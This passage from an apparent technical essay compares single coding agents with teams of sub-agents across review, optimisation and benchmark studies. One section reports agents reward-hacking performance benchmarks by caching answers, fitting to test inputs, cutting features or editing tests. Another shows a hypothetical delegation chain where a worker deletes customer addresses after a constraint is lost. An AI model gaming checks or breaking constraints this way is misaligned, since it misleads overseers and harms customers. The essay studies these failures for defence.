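*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of several specialised reviewers with one general reviewer. One of the systems tested, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each review one aspect of quality, such as security, performance or naming. Each agent writes a comment, checks it and cleans it up, and a final model call combines the results. The single-agent version puts the instructions of all 18 into one prompt. The researchers also built a second pair of systems,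 in which each agent in the multi-agent version had one specialised checking tool and the single agent had all of them. Every system ran on GPT-4o-mini and reviewed the same 328 Java changes.

| System | Accurate | Partly accurate | Requests a useful change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, merged prompt | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
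| Specialists with one checking tool each | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The merged prompt did better than the 18 specialists while using one twenty-ninth of the tokens. When another model revised the code, the versions based on the specialists' comments had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 categories. But the two sets of versions had almost the same number of security problems per change, 0.50 and 0.46.

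The results with tools are more mixed. Li and colleagues call the single agent's comments "slightly less" accurate, but the gap is 11 points, or about 37 comments. The single agent leads only if partly accurate comments also count. A team that mainly wants to avoid wrong comments might reasonably prefer the specialists, even though they use almost ten times as many tokens.

Language models graded each system's comments rather than counting how many of the real bugs it had found. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. The experiment is still useful because the first pair has the same model and much the same instructions. Splitting those instructions among 18 agents and adding steps for each agent to check its work brought no overall benefit.

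Commercial products nevertheless use several reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search a change in parallel and then verify each other's candidate bugs. Each agent looks for a different class of issue, according to the product's Anthropic documentation. The company's own figures are impressive:

- Before it used the system, 16% of its proposed changes received substantive review comments, and now 54% do.
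- The system finds something in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings.
- Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

The last figure is much better than the 14% precision in Semgrep's study would suggest. Newer models and the verification step probably explain part of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. Semgrep's researchers examined every finding, while a busy engineer may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it as incorrect. Anthropic's figures also cover all bugs, not only security flaws, and don't measure recall.

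A review by Anthropic's team of agents costs $15–25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. Commenters quoted by InfoQ (2026) thought this might be impractical for teams with many changes. In Yang and colleagues' test, one pass by Opus 5.5 cost $0.44 and took less than two minutes. The jobs are different, but $20 would buy about 45 such passes. Anthropic has not shown that its team of agents finds more than repeated passes by one agent would.

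### What a performance optimiser does

An optimiser starts with a profiler, because programmers and models often guess wrongly about what makes a program slow. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose profiler interrupts the program 100 times a second and records which function is running. If 80% of the samples fall in one function, removing everything else would save at most 20% of the time. The system discards samples taken during data loading and has a separate model call summarise the rest, so the raw output doesn't fill the agent's context.

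The agent then proposes a change. PerfAgent rebuilds the project and runs only the tests that the change affects. If they pass, it measures the program's speed, profiles it again and prompts the agent to continue. After up to five rounds, it keeps the fastest correct version, which may not be the last.

In one task, the agent had to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Its first two attempts took shortcuts in Python. But 80% of the time went on creating small objects in the underlying compiled C code, which an ordinary Python profiler can't measure. Once the agent had this information, it wrote a new C routine and eventually made the operation 5.87 times as fast. The system discarded the fifth attempt because it was slightly slower than the fourth.

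### Results on real repositories

*SWE-Perf* (2025) introduced the first dataset for optimising the performance of whole repositories and found a large gap between models and human experts. *GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, contains 102 tasks from ten codebases. An agent succeeds only if its version passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert programmer's speed-up.

When GSO launched in May 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of tasks in one attempt. The agents often misidentified the cause of slowness or made trivial changes, such as adding compiler settings that the project already used. They also struggled outside Python. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of Python tasks but only 4% of those involving C or C++. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had become the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update.

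Using GPT-5.1, PerfAgent solved 39.2% of GSO tasks and the general agent OpenHands solved 19.6%. On the Lite version of another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, the scores were 74% and 26%. PerfAgent also beat the best of five ordinary attempts, chosen with knowledge of the results, and cost much less. This is good evidence that feedback from the profiler and tests, rather than extra attempts, caused most of the gain. Extra attempts were an obvious alternative explanation, especially because Shetty and colleagues had found that eight short attempts beat one long one.

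PerfAgent is not evidence that the job title "performance optimiser" helps, because it adds measurements, tests and a loop to an ordinary coding agent. None of these studies of reviewers or optimisers changes the role while keeping the tools, instructions and number of attempts the same, so the effect of the role itself remains unknown for both specialists.

Access to the codebase doesn't seem to be enough either. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and Gu, 2026) found that letting agents explore the repository produced more correct changes but not faster programs. The experts' versions were 15.5 times as fast as the originals overall.

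### When the optimiser games the measurement

An optimiser's test is easy to run, but an agent can cheat on it. Shetty and Jain (2025) checked solutions to GSO's tasks with a detector that asks GPT-5 several times whether a change is a real improvement and takes the majority answer. On average, 30% of a model's solutions gamed the benchmark, and 18% of all attempts gamed it and still passed the correctness tests. Some solutions stored answers for reuse, fitted the program to the test inputs or removed features to save time.

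The agents did this even though the benchmark's prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tells them to keep the program's behaviour the same and not to optimise only for the inputs in the test. The detector can make mistakes, although the researchers manually checked hundreds of its verdicts to adjust it.

Work on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips, has the same problem. *SpecBench* (2026) includes 43 kernel tasks in which the agent sees one set of measurements and the researchers keep another private. They count a change as reward hacking if it improves the visible measurements but not the private ones. For example, a kernel might become twice as fast for the few matrix sizes the agent can test but no faster for others. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar split to examine thousands of runs on kernels and algorithms.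 A verifier with private inputs can detect this kind of cheating, but a second optimiser that sees the same measurements as the first can't.

Agents can also modify the tests or the scoring code, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on general agent benchmarks mostly increased from one model release to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. Newer models may therefore cheat less, but an orchestrator shouldn't rely on that.

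The release review's optimiser could produce a misleading measurement without intending to cheat. Its instructions are to time each version ten times and compare the medians. Suppose the query takes 40 milliseconds, and the optimiser adds a cache that stores each customer's record for ten minutes. The first run takes 40 milliseconds and the other nine take one each, so the median falls fortyfold. Real customers wouldn't see that speed-up, because they don't log in ten times in a row.

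### When the two specialists disagree

Suppose the orchestrator had left out its ban on caching login results. The performance optimiser replays a day of real logins and finds that 60% of lookups can use the cache, which cuts the average lookup time from 40 milliseconds to about 17. Every test passes. But the security reviewer objects that the shop's other services can read the cache, which now contains customers' home addresses, and that a customer whose account the shop has just blocked could still log in for up to ten minutes.

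The optimiser can report an exact measurement, while the reviewer can only describe something that might happen. An orchestrator that simply weighs the two reports could therefore easily favour the cache. A speed score won't correct this mistake because it leaves out other qualities, such as memory use and maintainability, as *GSO* (2025) acknowledges of its own metric.

The orchestrator can settle part of the disagreement by having a sub-agent check which services can access the cache and whether blocking a test account takes effect immediately. It can also ask the optimiser for another solution. If an index (a lookup structure inside the database) cuts the query to 12 milliseconds, it beats the cache without storing customers' data anywhere new, which resolves the disagreement.

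If no such solution exists, someone has to decide whether saving 23 milliseconds per login is worth the exposure. If a company rule forbids personal data in shared caches, the orchestrator can apply it without asking anyone. Otherwise, the decision belongs to the person responsible for the customers' data, because a request to review a change doesn't authorise an agent to accept a new risk on that person's behalf. The orchestrator should give that person the measured saving, the exposed fields and the alternatives it tried, and keep the old query until they answer.

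*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should review agents' code and that humans should step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. Storing personal data in a new place would be a sensible threshold, and it should trigger human review even if the reviewing agent doesn't object, because the agent may not notice the problem. All three models in Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's test consistently missed flaws that depended on knowing which data fields were for internal use only, since the code alone doesn't contain that information. The orchestrator would have to include a list of sensitive fields in the handover.

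Specialists can also agree on a wrong answer. The developer behind Tech Trenches used two review sub-agents, one for architecture and security and one for coding conventions. They caught a serious flaw that would have let any user write to any chat. But both also approved a rule that hid the copy button from visitors who weren't logged in, because visitors should have read-only access. The developer overruled them because copying text to the clipboard changes nothing on the server.

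## Sub-agents compared with a single agent at known cost

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which an orchestrator sends several sub-agents to search for information at the same time. Anthropic reported gains from this design, which used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic found token use alone explained 80% of the variance in the system's performance.

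This has two possible interpretations. Sub-agents may just be a way of using more tokens, in which case a single agent allowed the same number would do as well. Or a single agent may be unable to use that many tokens productively, because its context fills up or it stops before the task is done, and sub-agents make the extra use possible. A comparison that doesn't account for token use can't distinguish between the two.

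Suppose a single agent solves 40% of tasks and a team that costs twice as much solves 55%. The single agent can make two attempts for the same cost as the team. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 64% of the time, so the single agent does better when the user can recognise a correct answer. If nobody can tell which attempt is correct, the second one helps much less, and the team may be the better choice.

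Giving both systems the same limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because one of them may not reach it, as happened with the plain agents in AOrchestra's tests. Researchers can instead record the score throughout each run and compare the systems when they have spent the same amount. They can also give the single agent whatever is supposed to explain the team's success, such as an instruction to check its work, and see how much of the gap remains.

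### Six benchmarks, five designs

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared the widest range of designs. They tested five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

Besides a single agent, the designs were:

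- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task, and reviews what its sub-agents return.
- **Decentralised:** agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but its sub-agents can also message each other.

The table shows average success rates for the centralised design, which is the closest to the systems described so far.

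| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
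| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The gain on Finance-Agent is large, at 28 percentage points. One sub-agent can study regulatory news while others go through company filings and assess the effect on operations, and none needs the others' results. A single agent did these steps in sequence and lacked the capacity to explore any of them in depth.

All four multi-agent designs did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%. PlanCraft tasks often take only a few steps. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. The centralised system assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe is immediate and every agent can already see the inventory.

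Averaged over all six benchmarks and four multi-agent designs, the change was −0.3%. Decentralised agents did somewhat better than the centralised system on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), so an orchestrator isn't always the best choice even where using several agents helps.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the designs for total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task. That is very few for an agent, and when several agents share them, each can do little reasoning. It is also doubtful that the systems used the same number of tokens. The single agent and the centralised system had almost equal overall success rates (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which is possible only if the centralised system used about three times as many tokens. The researchers probably matched the token limits more closely than the tokens used.

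### What "17.2 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. The first figure does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a system that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

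The paper defines two measures. The task-level measure is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A_task = E_multi / E_single.

Calculated from the average success rates, this ratio is 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents and 1.01 (53.7/53.4) for the centralised system. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the run records.

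This second measure is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to coordination failures between agents, but elsewhere counts none for independent agents, because they never coordinate. The paper also applies one fixed value per design to all six benchmarks, so the measure can't show whether errors spread more in one kind of task than in another. In the paper's statistical model, the measure had no significant effect on performance by itself.

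The evidence that checking helps is more direct. Designs in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6% more.

### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues also built a regression model that predicts a configuration's success rate from features such as the base model's ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score on the task. To test it, they fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the success rates of the rest, and repeated this until every configuration had been held out once. The model explained about 37% of the variance in success rates across the held-out configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373).

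The same equation picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because choosing requires only ranking the designs correctly. For example, if it predicts 30% for a single agent and 35% for a centralised system, and the true figures are 50% and 60%, both predictions are far off but the centralised system is still the right choice.

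The coordination measures helped very little in predicting the score. An equation with only the base model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reached an R² of 0.360.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, made stronger claims. It reported a cross-validated R² of 0.513 and an R² of 0.89 when the equation predicted results on a benchmark left out of the fitting. After adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores on an unfamiliar type of task is difficult. The 87% figure is the same in both versions, even though the data and the fitted equation changed. That figure is better evidence about choosing a design for these six benchmarks than about choosing one for a new kind of work.

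### Cohere's teams of coding agents

The AI company Cohere tested newer models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026). In each task, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but can't read. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

In Cohere's system, a leader assigns subtasks to workers in a shared workspace, and each worker sees only its own subtask. @IT reports these results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI:

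| Instructions | Single agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.1% | 61.8% | 9.7 points |
| Staged: investigate and plan, implement, verify | 57.7% | 63.1% | 5.4 points |

Telling the single agent to work in stages raised its score by 5.6 points, more than half of the team's original lead. The team gained only 1.3 points from the same change. Part of the apparent benefit of having workers therefore came from investigating before writing code, which a single agent can also do.

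The teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent. Cohere then tried using workers in only one stage, with the leader doing the rest. A team that used workers only for investigation and planning scored 63.6% and cost $249 for all 200 tasks. Using workers at every stage scored 63.2% and cost $510. (In both of these teams, the leader kept working while the workers were busy, which took about a fifth less time than waiting but hardly changed the score.)

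This result makes sense because the only way to learn what the original program does is to run it, and several workers can explore different commands at the same time. The leader then reads their findings and writes the code itself, so the parts are more likely to fit together. Adding workers at the implementation stage only divides the plan into smaller pieces and provides no new information about the original program.

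Cohere also replaced the investigating workers with Luna, a much cheaper GPT-5.6 model. The agent team then scored 60.5%, achieving about half of the all-Sol team's gain over a single agent for 14% of the extra cost. The score was 59.6% with two Luna workers and 61.8% with 16, at a cost of $155 for the latter. Adding Luna workers for implementation or verification stopped helping after four.

The best stage to delegate may be different when a task comes with a good specification. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing code of 16 Python libraries, with the structure, documentation and tests available. Delegating implementation worked best for eight of ten team configurations. But a single agent already passed every test in 12 of the 16 tasks, so Cohere treats this result as only suggestive.

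Cohere's comparison doesn't show what a single agent would achieve at the same cost of $249. Lyu and colleagues at the University of Illinois came closer to showing this.

### Sub-agents in Codex

Lyu and colleagues compared Codex runs in which its built-in sub-agents were forbidden with runs in which the main agent could decide when to use them. They used 30 random tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, in which an agent builds a Python library from a written description alone. Each run ended when the agent declared the work finished or after four hours, and they scored snapshots of the code taken every five minutes.

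| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With sub-agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 |

(The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare token use.)

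Sub-agents raised the score by about 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. More than half of the largest gain, 2.5 of 4.7 points, came from one task, a program called hush, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. Two runs of the same system on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so detecting an effect this small requires many tasks.

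At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better. After $3 of spending on NL2Repo, the single agent had reached 67.1% and the team 31.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the team had no working program at that point. The team moved ahead only after spending about four times the single agent's average total.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, sub-agents shortened the average run on NL2Repo from 27 minutes to 19 but made no real difference on ProgramBench. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules built in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none pass until an agent has connected the parts. With the newer models on ProgramBench, sub-agents lengthened the average run from 18 minutes to 24 for GPT-6 Sol and shortened it from 61 minutes to 52 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

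On ProgramBench, the team with cheaper Luna sub-agents cost slightly more than the single agent and scored 74.0%, about two points lower. Cohere's Luna workers may have done better because they only investigated, while Sol wrote the code.

### How much of the gain comes from checking

The gain on ProgramBench was larger for difficult programs, so Lyu and colleagues looked more closely at 16 of them. They read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and every one had stopped right after a check passed. Some of these checks were very narrow. One agent rebuilding a database tool never tested it with a database.

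The researchers then added a short instruction telling the single agent to try every command, option and input format of the original program and record the results, then write the code and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. The table shows the average change in score, with the change in cost in brackets.

| Model | Single agent | Using sub-agents | Adding the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
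| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points (+275%) | +6.7 points (+50%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points (+291%) | +0.8 points (+5%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points (+176%) | −1.5 points (−9%) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the instruction to a single agent achieved about three-quarters of the average gain from sub-agents, for a fraction of the extra cost. On atlas, a database schema tool, the single agent scored 47% without the instruction and 75% with it, while the team scored 77%. But a few tasks like this account for much of the average gain. The median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from sub-agents, so on a typical hard task the instruction left most of the gap between the single agent and the team.

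The amount of checking doesn't fully explain the gain either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team typically ran 17 tests comparing its program with the original, and the single agent ran 15. The single agent with the extra instruction ran more than either, about 24, but scored lower on average than the team. The choice of behaviours to check probably matters as much as the number of checks.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that sub-agents help less with newer models because a newer single agent does more checking itself. On atlas, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone and sub-agents added two points. However, ten of the 16 hard tasks were also in the random sample, where their median gain from sub-agents rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The decline on the hard tasks must therefore come mainly from the other six, including atlas, or from variation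 between runs, so it is too early to expect the benefit to disappear with the next model.

The instruction didn't raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score when the same model ran in DeepSeek's agent program instead of Codex. On each of four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no original program to run, the single agent did worse when told to check every example in the written description. Most software projects don't come with a working copy of the finished program, so agents can rarely check their work as easily as they can on ProgramBench.

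### When neither system may stop early

Lyu and colleagues chose three hard ProgramBench tasks and told the agent to continue each time it stopped, to remove the effect of stopping early. A single agent could work for up to 20 hours, while the team usually had four hours because it cost much more per hour. The researchers also told the team to use sub-agents aggressively, so these runs don't represent ordinary use.

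The single agent usually led early at equal cost, but then its progress slowed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team eventually overtook it on two of the tasks. On delta, a tool for displaying changes to files, the team finished 16 points ahead, although it cost $1,201 and the single agent $260. The team was also clearly ahead there at equal cost. On lightningcss, a tool that compresses web style sheets, its lead was negligible. On solar, a compiler, the team finished 20 points behind.

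One possible reason for the team's late progress is that its sub-agents start with an empty conversation. The researchers took the code that a single agent had written after 8 to 12 hours and had the agent either resume its old session or start afresh and clear its context every three hours. The agent progressed faster in the first hour when it started afresh, on all three tasks and with both models tested, but the final scores were usually close.

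The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than when it resumed. Fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried many options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A new team started from the same code improved sooner than the fresh single agents but gained no more for the same money. Starting a fresh single agent is therefore a cheap step to try before adding sub-agents to a stalled project.

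The team also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median number of files was 20 for the team and one for the single agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 26 and 21, so the newer single agent divides its code more without help. On delta, where the team's advantage was largest, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file with both models, which suggests that modularity helped the team. But when the researchers gave a single agent there the team's instruction to split the work into modules and test each one, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

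Modules can also break when an agent changes code that they share. On solar, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which is how every import line ends. It then ran 27 tests of its own, but all of them used one-line programs, so it missed the error. On lua, an interpreter for a programming language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each standard library to a sub-agent. Some of the libraries needed access to the core's record of active function calls, but no agent was responsible for providing it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

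A smaller test with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave results similar to the main study's. On ten random ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, with nearly all the gain on the hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo tasks, they didn't help. But when Opus 5.5 had to keep working, the team beat the single agent on the solar task, 91.5% to 81.3%, at less than twice the cost. This suggests that the GPT-5.6 Sol team's failure on that task was not inevitable.

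### A much larger gain from a separate validator

Factory, a company that sells a coding agent called Droid, reports far larger improvements. In *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026), an orchestrator directs an implementer, which writes the program, and a validator, which designs tests before the implementer starts. The implementer receives only directives about which features are missing or wrong, not the tests themselves, so it can't write code just to pass them.

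On 24 hand-picked ProgramBench tasks, the median score rose from 56.7% to 89.3% with Claude Fable 5, from 45.1% to 75.4% with Kimi K3 and from 48.6% to 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus replaced Fable on six tasks because of safety blocks. Factory ran each system only once per task and did not try to match their spending. On gdal, a program for processing maps, the three-role system used 14 times as many credits as the single agent. The validator accounted for only 2% of the three-role system's spending and the implementer for 97%.

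Luan argues that the budget wasn't the real difference, because each single agent stopped when it judged its work complete. That is a good point, but Factory didn't test the simplest remedy, which is to tell the agent to continue. On the solar task, Factory's single agent scored 49.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its three-role system scored 74.0%. A single agent with the same model reached about 66% in Lyu and colleagues' extended run. Their agent program and settings were different, so the comparison is rough, but most of Factory's gain on this task may have come from persistence.

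### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Cohere and Lyu and colleagues may come from how much work their single agents did. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench. Cohere's single agent scored 57.7% even with staged instructions, while the single agent in Lyu and colleagues' study scored 76.2% on a sample with a larger share of hard tasks.

The costs differ in a similar way. Cohere's most expensive team in that comparison cost $510 for 200 tasks, or $2.55 per task, less than half the $5.69 per task for Lyu and colleagues' single agent. Cohere's team scored 63.2%, while the single agent had reached 62.6% by the time it had spent $2 per task and 67.6% by $3. The samples and agent programs differ, but these results give no sign that a team achieves more for the same money.

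This could also explain a contradiction that Lyu and colleagues point out. They found larger gains on hard tasks, whereas Cohere found the largest gains on easy ones. A single agent that stops very early leaves even easy programs unfinished, and a team can complete them. An agent that works for longer finishes the easy programs itself, so only the hard ones leave much room for improvement.

Task structure explains much of the variation in Kim and colleagues' results. Financial research divides into separate investigations, while crafting an item is a short series of dependent steps. Rebuilding a program contains both kinds of work, and Cohere's cheapest successful teams delegated only the investigation. On this view, a label such as "coding" is a poor guide to whether sub-agents will help. It is more useful to ask which part of the job agents can do without waiting for each other.

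The results also depended on how researchers matched cost. Tran and Kiela's single agent did about as well as several agents with an equal thinking budget on short questions, where stopping too early matters less. In long coding tasks, a single agent often leaves most of its budget unspent, so the team gets the higher final score even though the single agent usually does better at the same price. The final score is still useful to someone willing to pay three times as much for a few more points, but they should first try the cheaper ways of getting a single agent to continue.

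### Whether the 45% threshold holds

Kim and colleagues suggest deciding whether to add agents based on how well a single agent performs. They report that once a single agent scores above about 45%, adding more brings diminishing or negative returns. Some limit is plausible, because a system that already solves most tasks has less to gain from extra agents but still has the overhead of coordinating them.

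The figure comes from their regression model. If a stands for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and P for the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the relevant part of the equation is

0.040 · a − 0.236 · P · a.

Adding agents raises the predicted score when P is below 0.17 (0.040/0.236). This threshold is 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, which the researchers convert to about 45%.

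The threshold is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The calculation also leaves out other terms in the equation that change when a system adds agents, such as the amount of overhead.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the single agent's score, P, remains significant under two stricter statistical tests. But the result for P alone shows only that all systems tend to do better on easier tasks. The threshold depends on the combined term, P · a, which doesn't remain significant at the 5% level under either test.

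Their benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. The single agent scored below 45% on three benchmarks, but the centralised system did much better on only one, the same on another and 19% worse on Terminal-Bench. On Workbench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, decentralised agents still improved the result. The rule fit individual models better, matching 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, each of those scores came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 points.

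In the later studies, teams still outperformed single agents that scored well above the threshold. Cohere's team scored 5.4 points higher than a single agent's 57.7%, and Claude Code's sub-agents scored nearly five points higher than a single agent's 90.7%. Below the threshold, Factory's system sometimes failed to help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on lnav, a program for reading log files, fell from 43.5% to 20.6%.

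These results test the rule imperfectly, because ProgramBench scores measure the share of tests passed, while most of Kim and colleagues' scores count whole tasks. The later teams also spent more than the single agents. At equal cost, Lyu and colleagues' ordinary runs fit the rule, since the single agents averaged well above 45% and the teams had no advantage. But no group averaged below 45%, so these runs can't show that the advantage begins there. And in the extended runs, the team was ahead at equal cost even where the single agent scored high, with a median of 77.7% against 75.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.0% against 92.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

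It is still reasonable to expect less room for improvement when the single agent is stronger, but 45% isn't a dependable cut-off. An agent could score 60% because it has reached the limit of its ability, or because it stopped after an hour with 40% of the program missing. Sub-agents may help in the second case, but so may an instruction to keep checking.

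## What goes wrong when agents delegate to agents

When a sub-agent creates sub-agents, the user's instruction passes through several agents before one acts on it. Suppose the owner of a web shop tells an orchestrator, "Speed up the payment page, do not touch customer data." The table shows the instruction at each level of a hypothetical three-level chain.

| Step | Instruction | What has changed |
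|---|---|---|
| Owner to orchestrator | Speed up the payment page, do not touch customer data | |
| Orchestrator to page optimiser | Make the payment page load faster. Don't change customer data | Reading and copying the data now seem to be allowed |
| Page optimiser to database specialist | The saved-address query is slow. Speed it up, and be careful with customer data | The ban has become a warning |
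| Database specialist to clean-up worker | Remove addresses that nobody has used for two years, so the query has less to search | The rule has gone, and the task breaks it |

The worker deletes the addresses, the query gets faster and every test passes. The reports that go back up the chain are true, so this isn't a false report of completion. But they don't mention customer data, because the last agent had no reason to think it mattered.

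No single step looks like a malfunction. The word "touch" was vague from the start, because adding an index changes a table without altering anyone's address. Each agent then reworded the rule to suit the next job, and only the orchestrator had the owner's original wording.

### Constraints lost in the handover

If a constraint has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handover, and losses are independent, it has a 0.95³ probability, or about 86%, of surviving three. With five such constraints, the chance that all of them reach the last agent is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

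A constraint can also lose its effect even when some version of it is passed on, as when the ban on touching customer data became advice to be careful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, a rule against deleting files outside the login module becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

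*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 short simulated office tasks. In each task, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified a requirement that had to be met first, such as a missing security approval. A second model call wrote the handover. An executor, which couldn't see the company's policy, then chose an action. The table shows how often the handover no longer presented the requirement as binding and how often the executor chose a forbidden action.

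| Handover | Requirement no longer binding | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summaries damaged the most handovers, but leaving the approval to a later agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. The fact that approval was missing often remained in the text. In a related test, 81.2% of executors with a weakened handover chose a forbidden action. Adding the missing requirement reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit label telling them to stop reduced it to zero. Telling the executors to stop seems to have mattered more than telling them about the requirement.

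These rates don't show how often real systems lose constraints. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement, and under the executor's standing instructions, a caveat alone did not count as an obstacle. The "several summaries" also came from a single model call that simulated a sequence of stages. But the experiment does show that a correct finding at an earlier stage offers no protection if the handover weakens it.

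Agents using newer models can also lose constraints in longer runs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 simulated business scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In one run, a coordinator asked a legal specialist about a customer discount. The specialist sent an approval with two conditions, a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewals. The coordinator never passed this approval to the agent in charge of the customer database, so the final entry lacked the conditions.

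Many of the agents in this study worked for different people or organisations, each with private information. That makes the study a harsher test than an ordinary chain of sub-agents, which all work for one user. The researchers claim only that these failures occur, not how often.

### Permissions inherited without need

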